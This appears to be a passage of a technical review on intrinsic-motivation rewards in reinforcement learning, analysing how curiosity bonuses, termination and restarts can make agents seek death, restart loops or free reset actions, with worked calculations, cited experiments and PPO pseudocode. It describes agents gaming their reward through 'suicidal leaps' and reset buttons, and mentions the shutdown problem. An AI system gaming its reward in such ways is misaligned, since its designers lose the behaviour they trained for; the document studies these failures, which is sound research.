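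Martin and colleagues relate their results to the shutdown problem, in which an intelligent agent may resist being switched off. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, and its designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. But they acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction is dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

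### Two rewards for surprise

Viteri and colleagues analyse two surprise bonuses, the Shannon reward (−log₂ q) and the Square reward (−q), where q is the observation's predicted probability. These bonuses show how the theorems might apply to curiosity.

| What the agent observes | Shannon reward | Square reward |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome it was certain of | 0 | −1 |
| A fair coin toss | 1 | −0.5 |
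| One of four equally likely outcomes | 2 | −0.25 |
| One of 1,024 equally likely outcomes | 10 | −0.001 |
| Nothing, after termination | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, termination is the worst outcome under the Shannon reward, tied with a perfectly predictable life, but the best outcome under the Square reward.

We can infer from Theorems 7 and 8 that the two rewards lead to opposite attitudes to death, although neither Viteri and colleagues nor Martin and colleagues draw this conclusion. The Square reward meets the conditions of Theorem 8 because it lies between −1 and 0 and is negative for every observation the agent thought possible. Theorem 7 requires the reward to have an upper limit, which the Shannon reward lacks, but the proof still works as long as the values are finite.

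### Negative rewards that favor survival

A negative reward does not always make dying the best choice. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) used the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step as the reward. This reward is never positive, yet the agent learned to survive.

The formula explains why. If the agent survives each step with probability p, and everything after death counts as zero, its value is

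V = ln p/(1 − γp)

With γ = 0.99, this is −0.51 for p = 0.99, −0.97 for p = 0.9 and −1.37 for p = 0.5. A safer life always has a higher value, because the agent receives the penalty for risking death while it is still alive. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so this reward violates the condition in Theorem 8 that rewards be bounded.

An ordinary penalty for dying can have the same effect, because it is part of the last reward and the done signal removes only what comes after that. In McDuff and Kapoor's driving task, the penalty for a crash was 10. With γ = 0.99 and the penalty at full weight, crashing would be better than driving forever only if a constant bonus were below about −0.1 per step.

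SMiRL agents also learned to survive. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues trained one with log p as its only reward, and after 3,000 rounds of training it played without dying. It did as well as an agent that received −1 for each death. In simulations of a two-legged robot on a cliff edge, a treadmill and a pedestal, the robot fell in fewer episodes with SMiRL.

Berseth and colleagues count the Tetris agent's deaths per episode, which suggests that an episode continues after a death. If so, Theorem 8 would not predict that the agent fills the board as quickly as possible, because dying would not have stopped the penalties and the sudden change of the board would have added to them. For the robots, whose joint angles are continuous, a narrow density could also have made log p positive.

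### Evidence from trained agents

No published experiment seems to show a purely curious agent learning to end its episodes early because its bonus was negative. Burda and colleagues state that negative rewards have this effect but do not measure it, and Yu and colleagues only predict it for negative entropy. Several agents trained with negative bonuses could not have shown the effect. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rewarded an agent in a maze with log p, and it learned to stand still. Every episode in the maze had the same length, so the agent could not end one early, and it lost the least reward by standing still.

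Yu and colleagues tested the underlying mechanism in a chain of five positions, where each step gave a reward of −0.05 and reaching the right-hand end terminated the episode. The agent chose a number between −1 and 1 and moved right only if the number was at least 0.8. With α = 0.2, random actions added an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which raised the net reward to about +0.09.

Yu and colleagues trained three versions of SAC nine times each. With α fixed, the ordinary version made hardly any progress towards the end of the chain. The version with a centred entropy bonus and the version with no entropy bonus both learned to reach it. In both, the average reward per step was negative again, so ending the episode was the best policy. When α was adjusted automatically, the ordinary version also learned to reach the end, but more slowly. When they made the right-hand end an ordinary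 position that did not terminate the episode, all three versions did equally well.

This result supports the claim that the sign of the net reward matters because episodes can end. But the negative reward came from the task, and the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so the experiment doesn't show an agent giving up a task to escape a negative bonus. The closest evidence for that comes from imitation learning, where agents with negative learned rewards have ended episodes early.

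Curiosity research probably lacks examples of this because the most common bonuses are squares or counts, which can't be negative, and because fixed-length episodes prevent agents from stopping early. When a bonus could be positive or negative, as in Savinov and colleagues' work, the designers considered episode length when choosing how much to shift it.

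## When dying or restarting itself earns a bonus

A bonus that is never negative usually gives an agent a reason to stay alive, but it gives the agent a reason to die if death, or the restart after it, earns more than continuing. This can happen when losing a life looks unlike anything else in the game, when the next episode starts somewhere the agent cannot predict, or when the restart erases the agent's record of where it has been, so that old places count as new. The incentive to die then depends largely on whether the agent's return includes rewards from the next episode.

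### Dying once and dying repeatedly

Suppose γ = 0.99 and every step gives a bonus of 0.01. The agent can reach a fatal spot in 20 steps, and dying there gives an extra 0.5. Staying alive forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.00.

If the return stops at death, an agent that dies collects 20 small bonuses and one large one. After discounting, the small ones are worth 0.18 and the large one 0.5 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.41, for a total of about 0.60, so the agent does better by staying alive. Death works like a goal that ends the episode, so dying is better only if its bonus is more than 99 times the ordinary bonus, a threshold of 0.99 in this example.

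If the return continues, the agent restarts after its death, walks to the fatal spot again and collects the 0.5 again. The value L of this loop is the value of one round plus the discounted value of all later rounds:

L = 0.595 + 0.99²⁰ × L

This gives L = 0.595/(1 − 0.818), or about 3.27. The agent therefore does better by dying every 20 steps as long as the bonuses stay the same.

The small bonuses contribute 1.00 of the 3.27, the same as they would without any deaths, because the agent keeps collecting them after each restart. The death bonuses contribute the rest. With a death bonus of D, the loop is worth 1 + 4.54D, so it is worth more than staying alive whenever D is positive.

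### When the death bonus fades

A bonus for the novelty of death should shrink as deaths accumulate. If the Nth death gives a bonus of 0.5/√N, the hundredth gives 0.05 and the loop is worth 1.23. The ten-thousandth gives 0.005 and the loop is worth 1.02, so the advantage of dying shrinks but does not disappear.

This calculation assumes that the steps after a restart give as much reward as the steps the agent would otherwise take. Usually they give less, because the agent passes through the beginning of the game in every episode. Suppose each step on the way to the fatal spot gives a reward of w, while an agent that stays alive still receives 0.01 per step. The loop is then worth 100w + 4.54D, which beats staying alive only if D is more than about 22 × (0.01 − w).

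| Bonus per step on the way to death (w) | Dying repeatedly is better while D exceeds | Deaths until D = 0.5/√N falls below this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.009 | 0.022 | 514 |
| 0.005 | 0.110 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.220 | 5 |

The last column is calculated as if, at each death, the current bonuses were permanent, as in ordinary value learning. If the start of the game is boring, the loop ends quickly, even though the first death earns 50 times the bonus of an ordinary step.

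An agent that stays alive also finds less novelty around it over time. If its own bonus falls from 0.01 to w, the loop becomes attractive again at any positive D. A death bonus that never fades is even more dangerous, because the other bonuses eventually shrink below it. Once each ordinary step earns less than 1/99 of the death bonus, dying is better even if the return stops at death.

### Deaths that look unfamiliar

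*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which introduced RND, contains evidence that dying can earn a bonus. It plots the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, deadly obstacles and few rewards. The agent passed through 17 rooms in this episode and picked up a torch for the first time. Four of the numbered spikes in the plot coincide with losing a life. According to Burda and colleagues, the smaller spikes mark fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so a few repetitions do not remove the bonus.

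Episodes in these experiments ended only at "game over", not each time the agent lost a life. The plot therefore shows that RND can reward a death within an episode, but it does not show whether ending an episode itself earns a bonus, or that the agent tried to die. In this episode, eight of the reward spikes coincide with narrow escapes from an enemy, twice as many as coincide with losing a life.

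Burda and colleagues also found that once the trained agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which would keep the RND bonus high there.

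A simple calculation supports this explanation. If each step beside a skull kills the agent with probability 0.1, an average visit lasts 10 steps, so the trained network sees few examples from each visit. The agent's returns may also have made it less cautious. It had already collected the game rewards it could reliably get, and its novelty return, unlike its return from the game score, continued after "game over". It would then have lost little by dying except the time needed to walk back.

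Neither explanation requires the agent to seek death. An agent that jumps over a skull is avoiding death, and it can repeat the jump only while it succeeds. Burda and colleagues report no death counts, so this behaviour is evidence of an attraction to danger, not of a death loop.

A death bonus from RND should also fade eventually, as images of deaths become familiar. This may happen quickly if all deaths look alike, but it takes longer if the agent can die in many rooms and in many ways, because each kind of death is novel at first.

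### Restarts that an agent cannot predict

A bonus for prediction errors never fades completely where outcomes are random. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model has an expected surprise equal to the transition's entropy. They do not apply this to restarts, but the calculation is the same if the restart counts as a transition and the next start state is random.

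Suppose there are K equally likely start states, and the features of each consist of a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The best prediction is 1/K in every position, and its squared error is

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K

| Possible start states | Smallest average squared error | Average surprise, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.3 bits |
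| 1,000 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Training never reduces these numbers. If everything else in the game is predictable, the bonuses for other steps shrink towards zero, and eventually only the restart earns a bonus. With two start states and a fatal spot 20 steps away, dying repeatedly is then worth 4.54 × 0.5 = 2.27, and staying alive is worth almost nothing. Dying once is worth 0.41, so the agent would choose to die even if no later rewards counted.

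This argument applies only if the software computes a bonus for the step from the last observation of one episode to the first observation of the next. If it discards that pair, the agent receives no bonus for a random restart. Under RND, random restarts among a small set of start states also come to earn little bonus, because RND only has to predict the fixed network's output for the state that appears, not which state comes next. If the environment generates a new level for every episode, the first observation may still be unfamiliar enough to earn a bonus.

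The published observations of curious agents on this point come from games with predictable restarts, where the agents avoided dying rather than seeking it. Burda and colleagues found this in their curiosity study even though the return continued after death. They attribute it to death taking the agent back to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent plays, while a new game brings back the familiar full wall. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing fixed starts with random ones.

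Agents do seek out other random transitions that they can trigger. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The games sometimes randomly repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step at the boundary would take it across. Its mean score at the end of training was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus.

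Burda and colleagues had built a similar trap in the curiosity study by adding a television to a maze and letting the agent change its channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. A death followed by a random restart would have the same attraction as the television or the room boundary, but the agent would have to reach the fatal spot each time. No experiment seems to have tested whether agents would keep going back to it.

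### Novelty memories that start blank

A restart can also earn a bonus when nothing about it is surprising. Bonuses that measure novelty within an episode reset their memory when the next one begins. *Never Give Up* (2020) combines this kind of novelty with novelty over the agent's whole training. Its episodic part gives the same bonus for a state the agent has visited thousands of times as for a completely new one, provided that the two are equally novel in the current episode.

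Suppose an episode has 20 tiles, each of which gives a reward of 0.05 on the first visit and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that visits one new tile per step earns a return of 0.91 and then has no rewards left to collect. If it dies immediately after the twentieth tile and its return continues into the next episode, it can collect all 20 rewards again. Repeating this forever gives a return of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, or 3.50 if the agent needs another 10 steps to reach a fatal spot each time. Dying itself gives no reward in this example, but the rewards never run out because each restart clears the memory of visited tiles.

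This incentive disappears if the return stops at death, because the return then excludes rewards from the next episode. It is also weak in a large world, because an agent that can find a new tile on every step has no reason to go back to the old ones.

E3B, NovelD and *Never Give Up* differ in how much a restart can renew:

- **E3B** can give a high bonus again for familiar observations. The network that computes the features keeps its training, but the bonus has no separate factor that shrinks with the total number of visits.
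- **NovelD** again allows each state to earn a bonus on its first visit, but a restart cannot restore RND novelty that has already faded.
- ***Never Give Up*** multiplies its episodic bonus by a factor for novelty over the whole of training. This factor can change how much a repeated episode pays, but the episodic memory still starts empty.

Sending the agent back to the start does not renew the bonus if the episode continues. In the invisible-path task that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, a wrong step returns the agent to the start without ending the episode, so E3B and NovelD keep their memories and the tiles near the start remain familiar. An agent could renew the bonus only by reaching the goal or the time limit.

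The closest thing to an observed death loop comes from an experiment that erased the agent's record of visited places at each lost life. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) divided the screens of Atari games into tiles and gave the agent a bonus of 1 for touching each new tile. Normally, the record of visited tiles was cleared at the start of each new game. With this schedule, the median score in Montezuma's Revenge over 25 runs was 3,500, and the best agent explored 15 rooms.

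With the record cleared after each lost life instead, the agents scored nothing. Videos suggested the agents made many "suicidal leaps". In each leap, the agent earned a bonus from the tiles it passed through, then died. Its death cleared the record, so it could earn the bonus again. Since a lost life did not end the game, a return could include the bonuses from several leaps even if it only counted rewards up to "game over".

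This fits the example with 20 tiles, but Stanton and Clune do not report how often the agents leapt or compare the return from leaping with the return from exploring. They call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it do not help, though a very different policy might do better. The agents may therefore have learned to leap because it was an easy way to get an immediate bonus, not because it was the best policy. The zero score is not evidence by itself either, since the agents also scored nothing when the record was never cleared, probably because the bonuses ran out before the agents could learn from them.

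### A reset that pays without ending the episode

A more controlled experiment gave agents a button that reset part of the reward calculation. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents in DoorKey-8x8, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agent received a bonus for relieving four internal needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Each need h started every episode at 0.5. The combined drive was

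V = 0.554h²(view) + 0.632h²(pick up) + 0.966h²(drop) + 0.406h²(door)

and the bonus at each step was the amount by which V fell. In half of the runs, the agent also had a free action that set all four needs to zero. It did not move the agent, restore the door or key, or end the episode. Pressing it at the start paid the whole initial drive, about 0.64.

Metoyer measured learning by the training-curve area, which is the success rate averaged over the whole of training.

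| Result over 20 runs per condition | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean training-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that learned the task | 20 | 4 |
| Mean bonus collected per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The free action therefore raised the bonus by less than 0.05 per episode, while most of the agents failed to learn the task. It could not have raised the bonus much further. The agent gains a bonus equal to any fall in V and loses the same amount when V rises, so its total bonus in an episode cannot exceed V's initial value of 0.64. After the first press, more presses can only recover what the agent loses as a need grows back.

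One possible reason for the failure is that a press removes the bonuses that guide the agent towards the goal. Under the formula, picking up the key without a press earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16 and opening the door earns 0.10. A press at the start sets these needs to zero, and in this version they do not grow back during the episode, so picking up the key and opening the door then earn nothing. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because agents with no bonus at all had a mean area of 0.286 in a separate set of runs, about twice that of the agents with the reset action.

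Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with the 14.3 percent expected from choosing evenly among the seven actions. Their choices remained much more random than those of agents without the button.

Earlier experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) show that this kind of failure can occur even when the reward favors solving the task. They used a similar bonus with three needs and an initial drive of 0.75. With a free reset action, 2 of 80 runs learned DoorKey-8x8, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An episode that missed the goal could return at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a path that pressed the button once or twice, reached the goal and returned at least 1.46. The trained agents averaged only about 0.7, so they had failed to learn a better policy that was available, and calculating the best policy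 would not have predicted their behaviour.

These results are a reason to be wary of resets that earn a bonus, but they do not measure an incentive to restart. In the earlier experiments, episodes lasted 607 to 635 steps on average, close to the limit of 640. A restart would also send the agent back to the beginning, which makes it less useful to the agent than a button that works anywhere. But if the return continues across episodes, a bonus that starts afresh in each one has no fixed total limit, so an agent could keep gaining from restarts long after the button's benefit had run out.

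A small penalty for pressing the button was enough to make the agents learn the task again. In one version of the earlier experiment, Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each press. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in all 20, although in seven of those runs they still pressed the button at least once per episode on average.

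## Letting intrinsic returns continue across episodes

Most of the incentives described so far arise because the agent counts any reward after an episode ends as zero. The main remedy is to keep adding up the intrinsic reward when a game ends and restarts, as if the two games were one. The agent still adds up the task reward separately for each game.

### Removing the done signal

Burda and colleagues let intrinsic returns continue across episodes in their curiosity study, where the agents had no task reward. The done signal can help an agent in games where surviving brings a high score, and they wanted to know how much it could learn from curiosity alone. They therefore ignored the signal and used the ordinary target r + γV(s′) at every step, including the last. Death is then "just another transition to the agent", which avoids it only if it is boring.

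This works because, when the return continues across episodes, adding a constant to every bonus shifts the value of every state by the same amount. Dying leads to the start state s₀ and surviving leads to some other state s′, so the difference V(s′) − V(s₀) doesn't change. The sign of the average bonus therefore no longer affects the choice between living and dying.

The incentive to wait beside a goal changes too. Suppose entering the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent receives a bonus of b per step beside the goal and b₀ per step after a restart. If its intrinsic return continues, waiting for one step before entering is better only when

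b − b₀ > (1 − γ)/γ

With an episodic return, b alone had to exceed this threshold, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. An agent that receives 0.02 per step everywhere would wait as long as the bonus lasted with an episodic return, but enters at once with a continuing one. With a continuing return, an agent that receives 0.02 beside the goal and 0.005 after a restart still waits, because the difference of 0.015 is above the threshold. Continuing the return removes the effect of the average bonus but keeps the effect of differences between places, which is the purpose of a novelty bonus.

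### Novelty in later episodes

The curiosity study let intrinsic returns continue across episodes to avoid confounding an experiment. Burda and colleagues argue in the RND paper, published two months later, that this also makes agents explore better. They write that an agent's intrinsic return should reflect all the novel states it could still find, whether in one episode or over several.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives the example of a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but success would greatly satisfy her curiosity. An agent with episodic returns would receive a return of exactly zero after a game over, which might make it too cautious. Alice's actual loss is that she has to replay the beginning, which is less interesting than what she could have been doing instead.

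Suppose Alice's attempt to reach the secret room succeeds 20 percent of the time. In intrinsic return, playing on safely is worth 1 and the start of the game is worth 0.8. If a game over counts as zero, the attempt is worthwhile only if the room is worth more than 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. If her return continues after a game over, a failure is still worth 0.8. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × room + 0.8 × 0.8, which exceeds 1 if the room is worth more than 1.8.

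Discounting limits this argument. At γ = 0.99, a bonus 500 steps after the restart counts for less than 1 percent of its size. A secret room that far into the next game adds almost nothing to the agent's return, so continuing the return across episodes mainly replaces the zero at the end of an episode with the value of the next game's opening. At γ = 0.999, the same bonus keeps about 61 percent of its size.

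### Why task returns still stop

If the task return also continued across episodes, an agent could find a reward near the start of the game, deliberately get a game over and repeat this forever. Burda and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping task returns episodic.

Suppose a coin worth 1 lies ten steps from the start, and the agent can die ten steps after collecting it. With γ = 0.999 and a return that continues across episodes, collecting the coin and dying every 20 steps is worth about 50. Playing on and finding a reward of 1 every 100 steps is worth about 9.5, so the agent would do better by repeatedly dying early. If the task return stops at the game over, collecting the coin and dying is worth 0.99, and playing on is clearly better.

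This strategy works less well with novelty bonuses because they usually shrink with repetition. The coin is worth 1 every time, but the opening rooms soon stop being novel. The strategy can still work when a restart renews the bonus, as described earlier, for example by clearing a memory of visited places.

### Two value estimates

An agent with one value estimate cannot easily combine the two kinds of return. At a game over, its target should include the future bonuses from the start state and exclude the future task rewards. But a single estimate V(s₀) gives only their sum.

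Burda and colleagues solve this by splitting the total return R into a task return R_E and an intrinsic return R_I. Because a return is a sum of rewards, R = R_E + R_I, and the agent can estimate each part separately. Its neural network has two outputs, called value heads, with V_E predicting R_E and V_I predicting R_I. Each return can have its own discount factor and its own rule for whether it continues after a game over.

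The rest of the method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One round of training works as follows.

1. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps, 128 in the RND experiments, in many copies of the game at once. It records the states, task rewards e, bonuses i and game-over flags d.
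2. For each step, it computes how far each value estimate was off, compared with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The game-over flag removes the next state's value from the task calculation only.
3. It combines these errors into an advantage for each kind of reward. This uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), in which a later error counts less by a factor of γλ per step. At λ = 0, only the immediate error counts. At λ = 1, the advantage equals the observed return minus the value estimate. Burda and colleagues used λ = 0.95.
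4. It adds the two advantages, with a weight of 2 for the task and 1 for the bonus.
5. It updates the policy with the combined advantage, and each value head with its own return. PPO limits the update by giving no extra credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 10 percent.

In pseudocode, with s[t+1] as the new start state whenever d[t] = 1:

```
repeat:
    play K steps; record s[1..K+1], e[1..K], d[1..K]
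    i[t] = RND error on s[t+1], divided by a running scale

    A_E = 0
    A_I = 0
    for t = K down to 1:
        error_E = e[t] + g_E * (1 - d[t]) * V_E(s[t+1]) - V_E(s[t])
        error_I = i[t] + g_I * V_I(s[t+1]) - V_I(s[t])

        A_E = error_E + g_E * lam * (1 - d[t]) * A_E
        A_I = error_I + g_I * lam * A_I

        R_E[t] = A_E + V_E(s[t])
        R_I[t] = A_I + V_I(s[t])
        A[t]   = 2 * A_E + 1 * A_I

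    for several passes over the recorded steps:
        update the policy by PPO, using A
        move V_E towards R_E, and V_I towards R_I
        train the RND predictor on the recorded states
```

The factor (1 − d[t]) appears twice in the task calculation, once to remove the value of the new start state and once to keep the new game's errors from flowing back into the old game. Applying it in only one of these places makes the return partly episodic.

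### A game over in numbers

The following trace covers four steps, with a game over after the second. To keep the arithmetic short, both discount factors are 0.9 and λ is 1. After the fourth step, the agent expects an intrinsic return of 1 and no more task reward.

| Step | e | i | V_E | V_I | R_E | R_I | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walks to a ledge | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.009 | −0.191 |
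| 2. Jumps, falls, game over | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.010 | −0.190 |
| 3. Starts a new game | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | +0.200 |
| 4. Picks up a coin | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 | +0.200 |

The returns are easiest to compute by working backward. On step 4, R_I is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. On step 3 it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on step 2 it is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01, because the intrinsic return continues past the game over. The task return R_E is 1 on step 4 and 0.9 on step 3 but zero on step 2, so the jump gets no credit for the coin in the next game.

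The fatal jump therefore has an intrinsic advantage of 1.01 − 1 = +0.01 and a task advantage of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. With a weight of 2 on the task advantage and 1 on the intrinsic advantage, the total is 2 × (−0.1) + 0.01 = −0.19. Changing which returns continue across episodes greatly changes this total.

| Treatment of the game over | Combined advantage of the fatal jump |
|---|---|
| Both returns stop | −1.00 |
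| Task return stops, intrinsic return continues | −0.19 |
| Both returns continue | +1.43 |

If both returns stop, the agent learns to avoid the jump mainly because it loses future bonuses. If both continue, it learns to jump because a new game brings the coin. All three rows use the same value estimates. In a real run, the estimates would gradually adapt to the treatment, which would shrink the advantages but not change which policy is best.

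### Details at the episode boundary

Software differs in whether the step that ends a game returns the last screen of the old game or the first screen of the new one. According to the documentation of CleanRL, a collection of single-file reinforcement learning programs, one version of the standard parallel environments returns the first screen of the new game. The simulator used by CleanRL's RND program can put this screen one step out of place, which does not seem to affect performance.

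The choice can still affect the agent's incentive to die. RND computes the bonus from the screen that follows the action. If that screen is the start of a new game, the agent gets almost no bonus for the fatal step once the start is familiar, however unusual the death screen was. If it is the last screen of the old game, the agent can get a bonus for reaching it, but the learner also needs a recorded step linking that screen to the new start. If the code discards that step, the learner can only guess V_I at the death screen from similar screens.

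Programmers also have to decide whether the agent earns a bonus for the restart itself. This matters most when the bonus rewards prediction errors and episodes start in random states.

Losing a life did not end the episode in the RND experiments. If the software marked every lost life as a termination, the task return would stop at each one, and the agent would become more careful with its lives. The intrinsic return would not change, because it is calculated without using these termination markers.

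The two returns need separate treatment at time limits. In the RND experiments, a game could last at most 18,000 frames, or 4,500 actions at four frames each. For the task return, the learner should bootstrap from the last screen, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for limits that are not part of the task. Their method leaves out the transition from the cut-off to the next start. For the intrinsic return, the pseudocode includes that transition by continuing from the next start state. Either treatment is defensible for a novelty bonus. Including the jump to the start reflects what happens to the agent, but the agent cannot foresee the jump unless it observes the time, so the jump adds noise to the value estimates.

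### The experiments on Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018, Burda and colleagues compared episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns on Montezuma's Revenge. They first trained agents on the RND bonus alone, with no reward for scoring points. The non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored more points. The best version used a discount factor of 0.999. One of its runs found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and the best return was 6,700 in four of its five runs.

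Burda and colleagues then added the task reward, with both discount factors at 0.99. Once again, agents whose intrinsic returns continued past a game over found more rooms than agents for which both kinds of return stopped there, but the difference was smaller and the mean scores were similar. They suggest that the task reward preserves useful behaviour that an agent driven only by novelty would drop once it became repetitive.

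A third comparison tested the effect of using two value heads separately from the effect of non-episodic returns. Both returns were episodic, so one head would have been enough. Burda and colleagues expected two heads to help by giving the network an additional signal to learn from, but the agents with one head did slightly better.

Separate discount factors had a larger effect on the score. Raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, presumably because rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart. Also raising the intrinsic discount to 0.999 lowered performance, even though agents trained without task reward had found the most rooms with that value. Burda and colleagues note this conflict but do not explain it. In most of their later experiments, they used a task discount of 0.999 and an intrinsic discount of 0.99.

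These results suggest that letting intrinsic returns continue across episodes helps the agent find more rooms, but they come from one game and a few runs. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge vary widely between runs because single choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right, can greatly affect the outcome. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their best settings with new random seeds, the results differed greatly.

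The results also don't show why continuation helped. The non-episodic agents may have taken more risks, as expected from the Alice example, but Burda and colleagues report no death counts that would confirm this. Continuation would probably have a larger effect in games with a single life. In Montezuma's Revenge, most deaths cost a life without ending the episode, so even the agents with episodic returns lost no future bonuses until they lost their last life.

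### Later use of the method

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns, though researchers have continued to use and test parts of the method.

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compared separate value heads for the task reward and the bonus with the common practice of adding the two and learning one value. The test was a maze game with a reward only at the goal. Two heads did better, both when the maze stayed the same throughout training and when each episode used one of 200 mazes. In the single maze, an agent without a bonus never found the goal. With 200 mazes, it reached the goal about half of the time, partly because some goals were close to the start. The bonuses improved little on this.

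This contradicts the 2018 finding that two heads alone bring no gain, though the games and bonuses differ. Part of the benefit of a second head may come from the extra training signal. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, gave an Atari agent a second head for RND rewards and found that its performance changed even when it chose actions using only the task head. They warn against directly comparing agents with and without the extra head.

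Their agent shows another use for separate estimates. It switches between following the task head and following the novelty head, sometimes several times within an episode, instead of adding the two values together.

An agent with two value heads can still have an intrinsic return that stops at the end of each episode, because a programmer can apply the game-over flag to both heads. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents, includes an RND agent that computes separate advantages for the task and the bonus and then adds them. This design would work whether the intrinsic return stops at the end of an episode or continues into the next.

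Libraries differ in what they offer under the name RND:

- **DI-engine.** The documentation of DI-engine describes non-episodic intrinsic returns, two value heads and separate discount factors, and then states that its own version leaves out all three "for simplicity".
- **RLeXplore.** In its example for use with CleanRL, the code adds the bonus directly to the task reward. With a standard learner, the game-over flag then cuts off both.
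- **AINE-DRL.** In this library by the developer devslem, the user can make each reward stream episodic or non-episodic and give each its own discount factor.

An agent trained with the RND bonus may therefore have a strong incentive to survive in one library and hardly any in another.

A learner can also let both the intrinsic and task returns continue across episodes and keep a single value estimate. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) does this with an RND bonus added to the task reward. Its target has no done factor, so the return never stops, and subtracting the average reward from every step, as it also does, is harmless. The design suits a robot whose task has no natural end. In a game with a coin near the start, it would let the agent exploit restarts to collect the coin repeatedly.

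### Worlds that change after each episode

When intrinsic returns continue across episodes, an agent loses little by dying if the next episode offers as much novelty as the current one. If every game starts in the same familiar place, dying usually lowers the agent's intrinsic return because it has to travel back to the unfamiliar parts. If the environment generates a new level for every episode, even the first room may be unfamiliar. Suppose the remaining novelty in the current level is worth 1 and a new level is worth 5 on average. With γ = 0.99, dying is worth about 4.95 and staying is worth 1.

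Leaving a level with nothing new left is sensible if the agent's only goal is to explore. It is a problem if the task is to finish each level, because the agent can give up on a difficult one and still receive novelty rewards in the next. The episodic task return discourages this only if the agent has already learned to expect a reward for finishing.

The bonuses that work best in such worlds make the problem worse. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), the paper that introduced E3B, examines three earlier methods for generated levels. Each uses visit counts from the current episode to multiply or limit its bonus, and all three fail to learn without these counts. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) shows that a bonus based on novelty over all of training starts high and then decays, while one based on novelty within the episode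 does not run out in the same way.

With an episodic bonus, the record of past observations is cleared when an episode ends, whereas an episodic return excludes rewards from later episodes. As the example with 20 tiles showed, an episodic bonus gives the agent a reason to restart if the return continues across episodes. Making the return episodic removes that reason but brings back the incentive to prolong the episode, so designers who use episodic bonuses have to choose which incentive is less harmful in their task.

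### Worlds where death is final

Burda and colleagues recommend non-episodic returns for simulated environments, where restarting is easy. But a robot that falls down a staircase may need a week of repairs or never run again. If training cannot resume, all later bonuses should count as zero, and an agent whose returns include them will take risks it should avoid.

The target can reflect cases in between. If the agent restarts with probability q, and only after k steps without reward, its intrinsic target at death should be

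i + qγᵏ⁺¹V_I(s₀)

If a restart is free and certain, q is 1 and k is 0, which gives ordinary continuation. If death is final, q is 0 and the target is i, as in an episodic return. With γ = 0.99, a repair that takes 100 steps reduces the value of the restart to about 37 percent of its value without the repair.

Training an agent in a simulator and then using it in the real world creates a similar difficulty. The continuing return suits the simulator, where the agent can learn from many deaths. But the agent also learns that it loses little novelty by dying, so it will be careful in the real world only if the task reward or an explicit penalty trained it to be.

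### Returns over a whole lifetime

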